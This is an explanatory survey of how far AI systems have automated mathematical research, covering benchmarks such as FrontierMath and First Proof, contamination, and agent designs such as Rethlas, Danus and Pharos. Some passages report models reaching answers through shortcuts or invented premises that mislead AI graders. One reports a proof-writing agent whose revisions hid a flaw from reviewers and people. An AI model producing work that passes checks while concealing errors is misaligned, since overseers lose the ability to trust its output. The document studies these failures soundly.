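# From graduate exercises to original discovery: how far AI has automated mathematical research

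## What separates an exercise, a dissertation and a discovery?

The automation of mathematical research is the attempt to have computers do the work of research mathematicians, which includes finding and checking proofs and coming up with the questions and ideas that lead to them. The attempt is as old as artificial intelligence. At the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program that could prove theorems of formal logic (Ochigame 2023, *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor*). For most of the decades since, computers did the calculation and people supplied the ideas. Language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, have changed that division of work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu 2026) lists, among the results for November 2026, a proof of the Riemann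 hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge found working with the AI model Claude.

Four years earlier this was still a thought experiment. Akshay Venkatesh, a number theorist who won the Fields Medal in 2018, wrote an essay called "Some thoughts on automation and mathematical research", and the Fields Institute in Toronto built a symposium around it in October 2022. The essay is about an imaginary machine called Alephzero, whose name plays on AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself. *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (Woit, 2022) reproduces the central passage, in which Alephzero teaches itself school and college mathematics and then does every exercise in Springer's Graduate Texts in Mathematics, a long series of doctoral textbooks. The next morning it is "let loose upon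 the world", and mathematicians download copies to run on their own computers. Venkatesh asked what would happen over the following decade.

According to the Fields Institute's abstract for the symposium talk *Tacit knowledge and partial automation in mathematics*, Venkatesh's essay drew attention to how mathematicians negotiate the value of results and reach consensus. As Gamburd (2026) notes in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Venkatesh was concerned only with Alephzero's effect on humans and set aside whether it might enter mathematics beyond human comprehension. Machines might force mathematical language to change so completely that a mathematician of 2022 and one of the near future could barely understand each other.

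For this purpose Venkatesh could stipulate what the machine was able to do, so his story skips a step. Alephzero is doing exercises one day and is a working member of the mathematical community the next, whereas a human student who has done the exercises is only at the start of a doctorate. In the comments under Woit's post, a reader then working at OpenAI judged that the best models were on track to master high-school mathematics. The reader thought competition problems would come next, and research one step after that, or perhaps two or three. At the time, people could only guess whether ability at exercises leads to ability at research. They can now test it, provided they are clear about what they are comparing.

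### Three kinds of work

An exercise is a problem given to students that is known to be solvable with the methods of its chapter or course. A dissertation is original research that a doctoral student submits and defends, usually several connected results with their context. An original discovery is a result, method or concept that nobody knew before and that mathematicians judge worth knowing.

| | Exercise | Dissertation | Original discovery |
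|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | A textbook author or teacher | The student and a supervisor, who look for something worth doing that a student can finish | Anyone; the question may itself be the discovery |
| Whether an answer exists | Yes, and the author knows it | Nobody has published one, and the expected answer may be wrong | Nobody knows beforehand |
| Where the method comes from | The chapter | The literature and the supervisor, with changes the student has to find | Known tools, an unexpected use of them, or something new |
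| How long it takes | Minutes to days | Several years | Anything from one lucky computer search to decades |
| Who judges it | A marker with a solution to hand | The supervisor and a committee, and often journal referees | Specialists, through refereeing, seminars and later use |

The addition of sets of integers offers an example of each. For a finite set A of integers, let A + A be the set of all sums of two members of A, including each member plus itself. If A is {1, 2, 3, 4}, then A + A is {2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8}, which has seven members. If A is {1, 2, 4, 8}, there are ten. A textbook might ask for a proof that n integers always produce at least 2n − 1 sums. The student lists the members in increasing order, a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ, and writes down the chain

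a₁ + a₁ < a₁ + a₂ < a₂ + a₂ < a₂ + a₃ < … < aₙ + aₙ.

It contains 2n − 1 different sums, so the exercise is done. A harder one in the same chapter might ask which sets reach the minimum exactly. (The evenly spaced ones do.)

A thesis could start from Gregory Freiman's theorem that if n integers produce at most 3n − 4 different sums, they all lie in an evenly spaced sequence of at most 2n − 3 terms. The student could ask how much of this remains true in clock arithmetic, where the numbers wrap round to 0 on reaching a prime p. The same statement is false there. A set holding slightly more than a third of the numbers on the clock always meets Freiman's condition, because 3n − 4 is then at least p and only p different sums are possible. Yet on a large clock most such sets are too scattered to fit into an evenly spaced sequence of 2n − 3 terms. So the student has to work out which version might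 be true before proving anything, and then deal with the steps of Freiman's argument that fail on the clock. The student may repair some of them, and may end up with a theorem for small sets only. A few connected results like this, with an account of how they fit with other people's work, would make a dissertation.

An example of a discovery is Imre Ruzsa's new proof, in the 1990s, of another theorem of Freiman's, about sets of n integers with at most a fixed multiple of n distinct pairwise sums. Freiman had proved the theorem decades before, but Ruzsa's method was new, and Timothy Gowers later used it in a new proof of Szemerédi's theorem, which says that every sufficiently dense set of integers contains long evenly spaced sequences.

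It would be a mistake to read the table as a ladder, though. A dissertation has to contain discoveries (modest ones will do), and a discovery can be much smaller than a dissertation. One of Ochigame's examples is the computer search with which L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin refuted a conjecture of Euler's in 1966. Euler had proposed, among other things, that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five smaller ones. Lander and Parkin found that

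27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

That is a counterexample, a single object that shows a general statement to be false. Anyone can check it by arithmetic, and no theory comes with it. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, similarly treats a benchmark score and the answer to an open research question as different achievements, rather than placing them on a single scale of capability.

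Contest problems, such as those in the International Mathematical Olympiad, can be very hard, but they belong with the exercises. Liu's reasons are that contests keep to a fixed syllabus, every problem has a solution, and a model can practise on many earlier problems. A contestant who is stuck knows that a short solution exists, whereas a researcher may be trying to prove something false, or something like the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms. Research also calls for skills that textbooks rarely explain. In Silicon Reckoner's *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis mentions formulating a fruitful conjecture and finding the right generalization.

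### Language models, agents and Lean

A language model is an AI system trained to continue text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. A model trained on enough mathematical writing can produce a proof in ordinary mathematical prose this way, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that each line follows from the one before, and a wrong proof can read as smoothly as a right one.

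An agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. Liu calls this software the harness and writes agent = model + harness. When the model outputs a request to search the literature, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The harness can also pass a draft proof to a verifier, a program or second model that checks the proof and reports its errors, and then return the report to the first model for another attempt.

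A language model used as a verifier can miss mistakes. Proof assistants offer a stricter check. Since about 1970, mathematicians have been able to write definitions, theorems and proofs in idealized languages that computers can interpret and check (Avigad, 2023, *Mathematics and the formal turn*). Lean is the proof assistant that appears most often in AI work. It displays the available assumptions and the goals, which are the statements that remain to be proved. The user, or a model, then enters a command called a tactic. For the exercise on sums, the induction tactic would replace the goal with two smaller ones, the starting case and the step from n integers to n + 1. When no goals remain, a small program called the kernel checks the complete proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. Users can build on results in a shared library, Mathlib, which Liu reports covers much of the undergraduate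 curriculum and a good deal of graduate material.

Rewriting a statement or proof in such a language is called formalization, and for modern research it can be slow. In 2020, Kevin Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot formalized the definition of Peter Scholze's perfectoid spaces. Ochigame reports that this one definition took thousands of lines because they first had to encode many other definitions and theorems. AI systems now do much formalization themselves, so several of the proofs of 2026 came with hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean, or more.

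To test AI on questions without known answers, many researchers use problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He left an enormous number of them, many short enough to state in a line or two. With Endre Szemerédi, for instance, he conjectured that a large finite set of integers cannot have both few sums and few products. Thomas Bloom began cataloguing the problems online in 2023. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the catalogue held 1,179 problems and classed 483 as solved. "Open" means only that the catalogue lists no solution, and some open problems had attracted very little attention. A 1981 paper had answered one of them in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors noticing.

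### Correct, new, publishable, important

The *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society*, a journal for shorter research articles, accepts only papers that are "correct, new, and significant", according to the society's *Journal overview*. The journal generally rejects minor variations on known results. An announcement that an AI has solved an open problem may establish only one of these three qualities.

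In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open. The agent's own verifier accepted 212 answers. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a reading of the question that Erdős could not have meant, often one that made it trivial. Of the other 13, nine were to questions already answered in the literature. The last four were at least partly new, but the experts judged that none would have made a research paper by itself. The results show that a count of correct solutions can include few new ones, though they are a poor guide to what AI can do now because much stronger systems have since appeared.

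For a result to be correct, the proof must be valid and the statement it proves must be the intended one. Lean checks the proof, but people have to read the definitions to check the statement. In *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience*, DeDeo (2023) retells an example that Commelin gave at the Toronto symposium. Commelin's team had formalized a difficult theorem by Scholze and Dustin Clausen that certain algebraic objects, called Ext groups, are zero. If the team had defined all Ext groups to be zero, the computer would have accepted the proof, but the theorem would have been worthless.

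A proof assistant cannot determine whether a result is new, because that depends on what others have already published or presented in seminars. A model may also reproduce an argument from its training data without any sign of having done so, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". Based on their literature searches, they describe their count of new results as an upper bound.

A result is publishable if a research journal's referees and editors would accept it. Publishable results are a very wide category, and they need not be important. Feng and colleagues propose a scale of significance with five levels. The lowest, negligible novelty, covers anything suitable for an olympiad or as an exercise for PhD students. The second, minor novelty, is for new results that fall short of a research paper. The third, publication grade, covers most of what professional mathematicians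 write. The fourth, major advance, is for results that would belong in one of the five leading general journals. The fifth is for landmark breakthroughs of generational importance.

Importance is the hardest of the four to establish because it depends on the judgement of experts in the area, and there may be only a handful of them. In DeDeo's account of Venkatesh's essay, a conjecture gains value by being linked to many other questions that mathematicians already consider important. Fame is therefore an unreliable guide. In July 2026 Alpöge, using Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement about when one polynomial map can undo another. A computer check confirmed it within a day. The counterexample disproves the conjecture in every dimension from three upwards, but Liu writes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which was still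 wide open in November.

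## How well does AI solve graduate problems whose answers are known?

AI's mathematical ability is easiest to measure on textbook problems, because nobody has to judge whether a solution is new or important. Alper (2025), in *Embracing AI and Formalization*, predicted that within a year or two computers would be able to do the homework and exam problems of every undergraduate mathematics course, and probably of the graduate courses too. The prediction has held up well for problems with a single checkable answer, but there is less evidence for written proofs, because a person or program has to grade them.

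### Textbooks and qualifying examinations

In many doctoral programmes, students must pass a qualifying examination between their required courses and their dissertation, about where exercises end and research begins. *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) describes a test of language models on questions from such an examination in stochastic modeling, the mathematics of queues, stocks and other systems that involve chance. After a first round on coursework, the researchers judged the best models to be on a par with doctoral students in the field. They then gave the examination questions to the two strongest, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for comparison, and marked the answers by hand. All three models are now long out of date.

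A broader test, *AdvancedMathBench*, followed in July 2026. Its proof-writing part has 200 problems from undergraduate examinations and textbooks, and 45 harder ones from doctoral qualifying examinations, graduate textbooks and a Chinese contest for university students. The model has to write a complete proof in ordinary prose, and a second model, trained on a large collection of experts' marks, grades it. Because the harder group has only 45 problems, each one changes that group's score by more than two percentage points.

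Other tests ask for formal proofs, which software can check, so they need no marker. In 2023 Zhangir Azerbayev and colleagues released ProofNet, a set of 371 problems, mostly from undergraduate textbooks, with statements written in an earlier version of Lean. *FormalProofBench* (2026) has 200 graduate-level problems. Each model had up to 40 turns per problem to search for existing results and run code before submitting its proof. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 33.5%, and the others were well behind. Models that ran code more often tended to do better, presumably because each run showed them their errors.

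That score, from March 2026, is hard to interpret because a model can fail such a test either by not finding the mathematical argument or by finding it but not expressing it in a form the computer accepts. The score is also old. Anthropic has since released several successors to Claude Opus 4.5, and AI systems now formalize whole research proofs.

### Olympiads

In 2024 Google DeepMind's system scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal, and needed three days for the hardest problem it solved. A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Alper had already written that the only open questions about the 2025 contest were how many teams would win gold and under what rules, since the contest's time limits and conditions matter little for a machine. The olympiad was no longer a good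 test of the strongest systems' limits.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath in November 2024 because older tests had become too easy. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that leading models scored close to 100% on two popular sets of school and competition problems, but below 2% on FrontierMath. Specialists typically needed hours or days to solve one of its problems. Terence Tao, who contributed to the project, thought AI might not solve the hardest ones for several years, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

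Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes four tiers of problems. The first three range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student. Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems. Each spent some weeks on a small research project, then condensed the result into one question with a checkable answer.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason and run Python programs, using up to a million tokens. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, often an integer or an algebraic expression. A correct answer earns one point, and anything else earns none. The model is told to explain its reasoning, but the explanation does not affect the score.

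The record on Tier 4 rose with almost every new generation of models, though under varying conditions. In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's staff typed the problems into the companies' chat websites, where the models could also search the web. They did the same for GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, after the automatic set-up kept timing out. GPT-5.4 then raised the record again (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). The AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system of cooperating agents, followed in May 2026. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, and that Epoch entered the problems itself so that the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model inside it, had solved 19% alone, so the agent set-up and the extra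 computing accounted for more than half of the result.

| System | Tier 4 score | Problem set | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original | 量子位 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original | Epoch AI |
| AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | 48% | original | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | corrected | 量子位 |
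| Claude Fable 5 | 90% | corrected | 量子位 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 98% | corrected | 量子位 |

Some of the jump between the fifth row and the sixth comes from corrections to the test. In May 2026 Epoch announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Two language models had looked for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked. On 12 June Epoch released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed seven, leaving 43. A model that solved a faulty problem correctly could have been marked wrong, so scores on the original set were probably too low, though it is unknown by how much.

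GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch has kept private. Across all runs by all models, AI has now solved every problem in the tier at least once. This took fourteen months from the launch, when Epoch suggested that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, wrote the last problem to be solved. Pantone said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own.

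### Right answers and wrong arguments

Pantone's remark about shortcuts points to a weakness of any test that marks only the final answer. A solver can get full marks by using a false rule. For example, if you put one, two, three or four points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the lines cut the disc into at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 regions. A solver who assumes that the number always doubles will correctly answer 16 for five points, but six points give at most 31 regions, not 32.

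Something similar, though less extreme, happened with the first Tier 4 problems that AI solved. 量子位 reports that AI had solved three by the time of the launch, and that the solutions relied on assumptions that were true but that the models had not properly justified. Such an answer is not a proof, though a researcher might still be glad of it, since a good guess can be the start of one.

Tests that mark the whole proof avoid this problem but cost more to run. *IMProofBench* (2025) uses both methods on 77 research-level problems. Each problem requires a detailed proof, which experts judge, and includes smaller questions whose final answers a program can mark. The models can search the literature and use mathematical software, as a researcher would.

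The most recent expert-marked results come from First Proof (2026), a project that sets research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. In October 2026 it gave ten such problems to five AI systems, with 24 hours each and no human help. Thirty reviewers met for two days to mark the anonymized proofs. Wrong answers could earn negative marks, so submitting nothing was better than guessing. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a harness that runs the same model many more times, solved nine for $1,888. Howlett (2026) reported in June, in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, that the best result in the previous round was six or seven.

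The model that scored 98% on Tier 4 solved 70% of a set of ten problems for which experts read the proofs. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different problems and the second is small. The reviewers also graded citations and exposition, which checking only a final answer doesn't assess. They found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

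Most research groups cannot afford thirty experts for ten problems, so many use another language model as the marker. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tests these AI markers against PhD-level experts, who graded AI solutions to proof problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. The researchers consider reliable marking at this level an unsolved problem, partly because strong models often reach a correct conclusion through a shortcut or an invented premise. Changing the marking model can also change which system ranks first.

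Checking proofs becomes harder when the system being tested can revise its work until a grader is satisfied. In the AI co-mathematician, one set of agents writes proofs and another reviews them. Zheng and colleagues found that when a writing agent could not repair a flawed argument, repeated revision sometimes left the flaw in place and made it harder for both the reviewing agent and people to detect. They say this was relatively rare, but it means that a proof that has survived many rounds of AI review may contain an unusually well-hidden error.

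### Had the model seen the problem before?

Solutions to the exercises in popular textbooks are easy to find online, and so are many old qualifying examinations. A model trained on them may reproduce a solution instead of working one out, a problem researchers call contamination. To avoid it, RealMath, a benchmark that *First Proof* (2026) discusses, uses only questions that appeared after the tested models' training data was collected, and Epoch keeps nearly all of FrontierMath private.

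OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it, including 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4 and their solutions. If that access had helped, OpenAI's models should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI held back. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the others. Epoch AI points out that neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro had also done worse on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see. There is no sign in these figures that leaked answers explain the scores.

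Even without leaks, it isn't obvious what counts as contamination. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss this in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a newer test made of open problems on which GPT-6 Astra scored only 3%. Following Tao, they describe a range from repeating a solution in the training data to applying or recombining known results, which can be good research. Students also recombine known results when they solve an exercise with a theorem from the chapter, which is the purpose of the exercise. The meaning of a test score depends on how close the known solution was to the one needed, and nobody can tell that from the answer.

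Questions with a short final answer also suit reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt many problems and adjust it towards the attempts that a program marks as correct. *First Proof* notes that this is true of FrontierMath. Because developers can most easily train models on problems that are easy to mark, scores on these problems probably overstate how well models can write proofs.

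### What the authors of a textbook have already decided

A model that gives a complete proof of an exercise it has never seen has still had a lot of help. The first chapter of Michael Atiyah and Ian Macdonald's *Introduction to Commutative Algebra* (1969), which many graduate courses use, has a good example.

The exercise is about polynomials that have an inverse, meaning another polynomial that multiplies with them to give 1. With ordinary whole-number coefficients, only the constants 1 and −1 have one. On a clock with four hours, where 4 counts as 0, there are others:

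(1 + 2x)(1 + 2x) = 1 + 4x + 4x² = 1.

Atiyah and Macdonald work with any commutative ring, a number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. They ask for a proof that a₀ + a₁x + … + aₙxⁿ has an inverse exactly when a₀ has an inverse and a₁, …, aₙ are all nilpotent. An element is nilpotent if some power of it is 0. For example, 2 is nilpotent on the four-hour clock because 2 × 2 = 0 there.

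For the harder direction, suppose that n is at least 1 and that b₀ + b₁x + … + bₘxᵐ is the inverse. The constant terms give a₀b₀ = 1, so a₀ and b₀ both have inverses. Every other coefficient of the product must be 0. The highest one gives aₙbₘ = 0. The next gives

aₙbₘ₋₁ + aₙ₋₁bₘ = 0,

and multiplying this by aₙ kills the second term, which leaves aₙ²bₘ₋₁ = 0. Working down one coefficient at a time, the solver arrives at aₙᵐ⁺¹b₀ = 0. Since b₀ has an inverse, aₙᵐ⁺¹ must itself be 0, and so aₙ is nilpotent. The exercise just before this one shows that an invertible element stays invertible when one adds or subtracts a nilpotent one. The solver can therefore subtract aₙxⁿ and repeat the argument on the shorter polynomial until only a₀ remains. Adding the terms back one by one proves the other direction.

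The reader has to invent very little of this. The book's hint is to prove by induction that aₙʳ⁺¹bₘ₋ᵣ = 0, which is the main idea, and then to use the previous exercise. The chapter has also just proved a theorem about nilpotent elements that leads to a second, shorter proof. Researchers who copy the exercise into a test may leave out the hint and the chapter heading, but the word "nilpotent" remains and is enough for a well-read solver to find the right theorems.

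The statement also contains the answer. Somebody who had only noticed that 1 + 2x is its own inverse on the four-hour clock would have to work out that it has an inverse because some power of 2 is 0. It isn't enough that 2 times some nonzero number is 0. On a six-hour clock 2 × 3 = 0, but 1 + 2x has no inverse, because the powers of 2 alternate between 2 and 4 and never reach 0. The same person would also have to decide whether to study only clocks or all commutative rings.

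## What does research require that exercises do not, and how are AI systems built to supply it?

Proving a stated theorem is only one part of a mathematician's research. Shurui Liu, who helped build several of the systems described below, divides research into a loop of six stages. In discovery, mathematicians observe phenomena and propose conjectures to explain them. In problem solving, they prove or disprove a conjecture, or compute an answer, and in verification they check the solution. In understanding, they work out why a proof works and which of its ideas is essential. Communication covers papers, talks and teaching, and in application they use the result in other problems or subjects.

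An exercise requires little of the student beyond problem solving. The systems Liu describes are designed for problem solving and verification, and people still choose most of the problems.

Even within problem solving, Liu finds five differences between contests and research. First, the scope of research is open, since the solver may need a method from any part of mathematics or one that isn't in the literature. Second, contestants can reuse techniques from past contests, but research methods often fail to transfer. Freiman's argument about sums, for example, breaks down when the numbers wrap around as on a clock. Third, the horizon is long. An agent may explore for days and a person for years, and one wrong lemma wastes everything built on it. Fourth, the reward is sparse, in reinforcement learning terms, because it is hard to tell whether a partial result is progress. Fifth, the data are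 noisy. Papers contain errors and leave out the intuition and failed attempts behind the finished proofs, so a model trained on them has probably seen few examples of how people find proofs.

### Routes and steps

Suppose a proof takes six steps and a solver can think of 20 plausible moves at each. There are then 20⁶ = 64 million routes, and a program that tried one a second would take about two years to try them all. If a textbook chapter narrows the choice to three moves a step, only 3⁶ = 729 routes remain, and the program would finish in about twelve minutes.

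Suppose the solver has picked the right route, the proof has 100 steps, and each step is independently correct 99% of the time. The whole proof is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If checking and repair cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1% a step, that probability rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Real mistakes are not independent, and a referee can often fix one and leave the theorem intact. Still, because the chance of an error grows with each step, a model that rarely makes a mistake on a one-page exercise can seldom write a fifty-page proof without one.

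A better model would improve both figures, and a better harness might too. Liu describes a harness as a system for managing context, the text given to the model at each step. Ideally, that text contains everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading.

### Finding a method

Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, describe Rethlas, an open-source agent that imitates a mathematician and a referee. One agent, the generator, writes a draft made up of lemmas and their proofs, which ends with the theorem in its original wording. A second agent, the verifier, adds hints for repair to its list of errors, and the loop ends only when it reports no critical errors and no gaps. (Aletheia uses a similar loop.)

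The generator keeps its notes from one round to the next, including those on failed attempts. The verifier starts fresh each round and sees only the draft and its references. According to Liu, models that check their own work reduce errors only slightly, and reading the reasoning behind a draft may distract a verifier.

The generator also has a set of short instruction files, or skills, that describe a researcher's habits, such as trying a simpler example or looking for a counterexample when a claim seems fragile. The agent may split the problem into smaller goals in several ways and pursue these plans in parallel. If every plan fails, it looks for a common obstruction among the failures and starts again.

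Rethlas finds methods from elsewhere using Matlas, a search engine for theorems. The version in these experiments covered about 13.6 million mathematical statements from research papers. Matlas turns each statement into a list of numbers and returns the statements whose numbers are closest to the query's, so it can find a theorem worded differently from the query. Rethlas can use search only in every other round, to make it reason without it in the rest.

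Ju and colleagues trace how this worked on a question that D. D. Anderson asked in 2014 about Noetherian local rings, which algebraists use to study a shape near a single point. An ideal is a part of a ring that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the ring. In a quasi-complete ring, the ideals in every shrinking sequence eventually come as close as one likes to the set of elements they all share. In a weakly quasi-complete ring, this must hold only for sequences whose ideals share nothing but 0. Anderson asked whether every weakly quasi-complete ring is also quasi-complete.

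A broad search led Rethlas to a simpler version of the problem, in which it only had to find a ring that passes the weaker test but has a quotient that fails it. (A quotient is what remains when some elements are set to 0.) The agent drafted three plans for building such a ring, but two made no progress. While working on them, it kept searching and found a theorem of Jensen's about which rings can arise as completions. (Completing a ring fills in its missing limits, much as the real numbers fill in the limits missing from the fractions.) Rethlas checked the theorem's conditions for the ring of power series on the cone x² = yz and found that they all held. It wrote a fourth plan around this example and finished the proof. The answer to Anderson's question is no, and Rethlas found it in about 45 minutes.

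Jensen's theorem has no obvious connection to the question, and Ju and colleagues think that someone without expertise in the area would have struggled to find it. The search engine reduced the number of methods to try, which is part of what a chapter heading does for a student. A companion agent, Archon, then formalized the proof in about 19,000 lines of Lean over some 80 hours and supplied several arguments that were missing from the prose version.

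### Building a long argument

Rethlas puts its whole proof into one document. The generator has to reread that document in every round, and two generators cannot safely edit it at the same time. This limits both the length of the proof and the number of ideas the system can try at once. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Danus*, present a successor that imitates a research group. (The first author is Jihao Liu; Shurui Liu is one of the co-authors.)

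In Danus, a main agent plans the work and assigns tasks to three to nine workers, each of which is a Rethlas generator. Each worker tries to prove one claim at a time. When the verifier accepts the proof, the claim becomes a "fact", and the system stores it with its proof and a list of the earlier facts it depends on. The facts and their dependencies form a graph that all the workers can search. A worker needs to read only the statements it will use, so its context stays short while the graph grows. The main agent has no tool for adding facts, so it cannot add its own unchecked mathematics to the proof.

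If a fact turns out to be wrong, Danus removes it along with everything that depends on it. In a project on singularities, the points where a shape fails to be smooth, Danus relied on a paper with a faulty definition of "nilpotent", a word that authors use inconsistently. The verifier treats cited papers as correct, so it missed the error, and human experts noticed it only when they read the manuscript. Danus then discarded 23 facts, found a correct reference and rebuilt the argument. In another project, it could not get the source file of a paper, worked from the PDF, and misread "dimension ≥ 3" as "dimension > 3". It reported settling every case except one, and a person had to find out why.

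Danus's largest published run was about matroids, combinatorial objects that record which members of a finite set depend on one another, as in linear dependence among vectors. Some matroids come from geometric spaces, and every smooth space has a tangent bundle, which describes the possible directions of movement at each point. The problem was to define a counterpart of the tangent bundle for every matroid, including those that don't come from a space. Over about five days, seven workers proved 3,157 facts, in chains of up to 54 facts. Jihao Liu and colleagues report that the final theorem depends on 664 of them, though Shurui Liu's notes give 499.

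A proof with 664 supporting facts needs an extremely reliable verifier. By the same arithmetic as before, the facts have a 90% chance of all being correct only if the verifier lets through fewer than about one false fact in 6,300. Jihao Liu and colleagues found very few errors, but Danus's work still needed human checking. Danus first gave an answer with fractions where the question asked for whole numbers, and it solved the whole-number version only after people pointed this out. One lemma in the manuscript also lacked a valid proof, although the lemma was true and the proof was easy to repair.

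Danus sometimes introduced errors when it turned its facts into a readable paper, because it compressed several facts into one or added unchecked linking sentences. The system therefore sends the finished manuscript back to the verifier. Even so, experts typically took a week or two to check results that Danus had produced in a day or two.

### Knowing whether a route is working

Shurui Liu reports that Danus limits stronger models by giving them tasks that are too small. Its successor, Pharos, is built for GPT-6 Astra. A Danus worker spent around ten minutes on a fact, while a Pharos worker may spend one or two hours on a much harder one. Workers can also run numerical experiments, and helper agents read the literature and look for new approaches.

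The main addition is a route board, a file in which the main agent records every approach, its progress and its obstacles. The agent starts with the techniques in the literature and adds new routes later. It has to judge from the workers' progress which routes to continue and which to stop, and the sparse reward makes this difficult. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), which presents a separate set of tools for research agents, warns that an agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long. Stopping a route too early can do just as much harm.

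A run from September 2026 nearly ended that way. In *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle*, Guo and Xie (2026) wanted a new proof of a theorem that Yoichi Miyaoka and Shigefumi Mori published in 1986. The theorem gives a condition under which every point of a given curve lies on a rational curve, which is a curve that, like a circle, can be traced out by a single parameter. The classical proof detours through number systems in which some prime counts as 0. Guo and Xie had already used AI to help them try several ways of avoiding the detour, and had saved the failed attempts in archive files for Pharos to read.

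About nineteen hours into the run, they received a progress report that proposed approaches they had already ruled out, and they suggested stopping. The Pharos team's rule was to continue as long as the system still identified a promising direction, and an hour later it reported a proof. It then emerged that somebody had forgotten to include the archives, so Pharos had been rediscovering the dead ends.

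The run took 19 hours and 57 minutes. Pharos recorded 82 dead ends and 420 proof attempts, and its verifier rejected 97 of 382 submissions. The final proof used four of the 273 facts in the final graph. It combined two of the seven main routes, so neither route was simply a success or a failure. Another team of agents later checked the main argument in Lean.

The two experts saw nothing in the first nineteen hours to suggest that a proof was near. A second run, with the archives, reached essentially the same proof in about ten hours according to Guo and Xie, or 11 hours and 38 minutes according to Liu. One run of each kind cannot establish how much time the archives saved, since two runs of the same system can differ by chance. But the result is what one would expect if published papers leave out information useful to a solver.

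A record of failures can also do harm. While developing Archon, Ju and colleagues observed that an agent became less persistent on hard steps when its context was full of its own failed attempts and pessimistic notes. They added a planning agent that starts with a fresh context and sends back a revised task.

### Catching mistakes

When a system can produce thousands of facts, even a small rate of false acceptances becomes a problem. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that confirming an error is easier than finding one. A reader told that line 7 of page 112 divides by zero can check it in a moment, but might otherwise have missed it.

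The OSVerify system uses separate agents to find possible errors and to judge them. An error proposer reads the whole solution, then each half, then each quarter, and lists everything that might be wrong. An error validator takes one suspected error at a time and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. It repeats each judgement 16 times, and the share of "substantial" verdicts is the error's score. OSVerify rejects the solution if any error scores above a chosen threshold.

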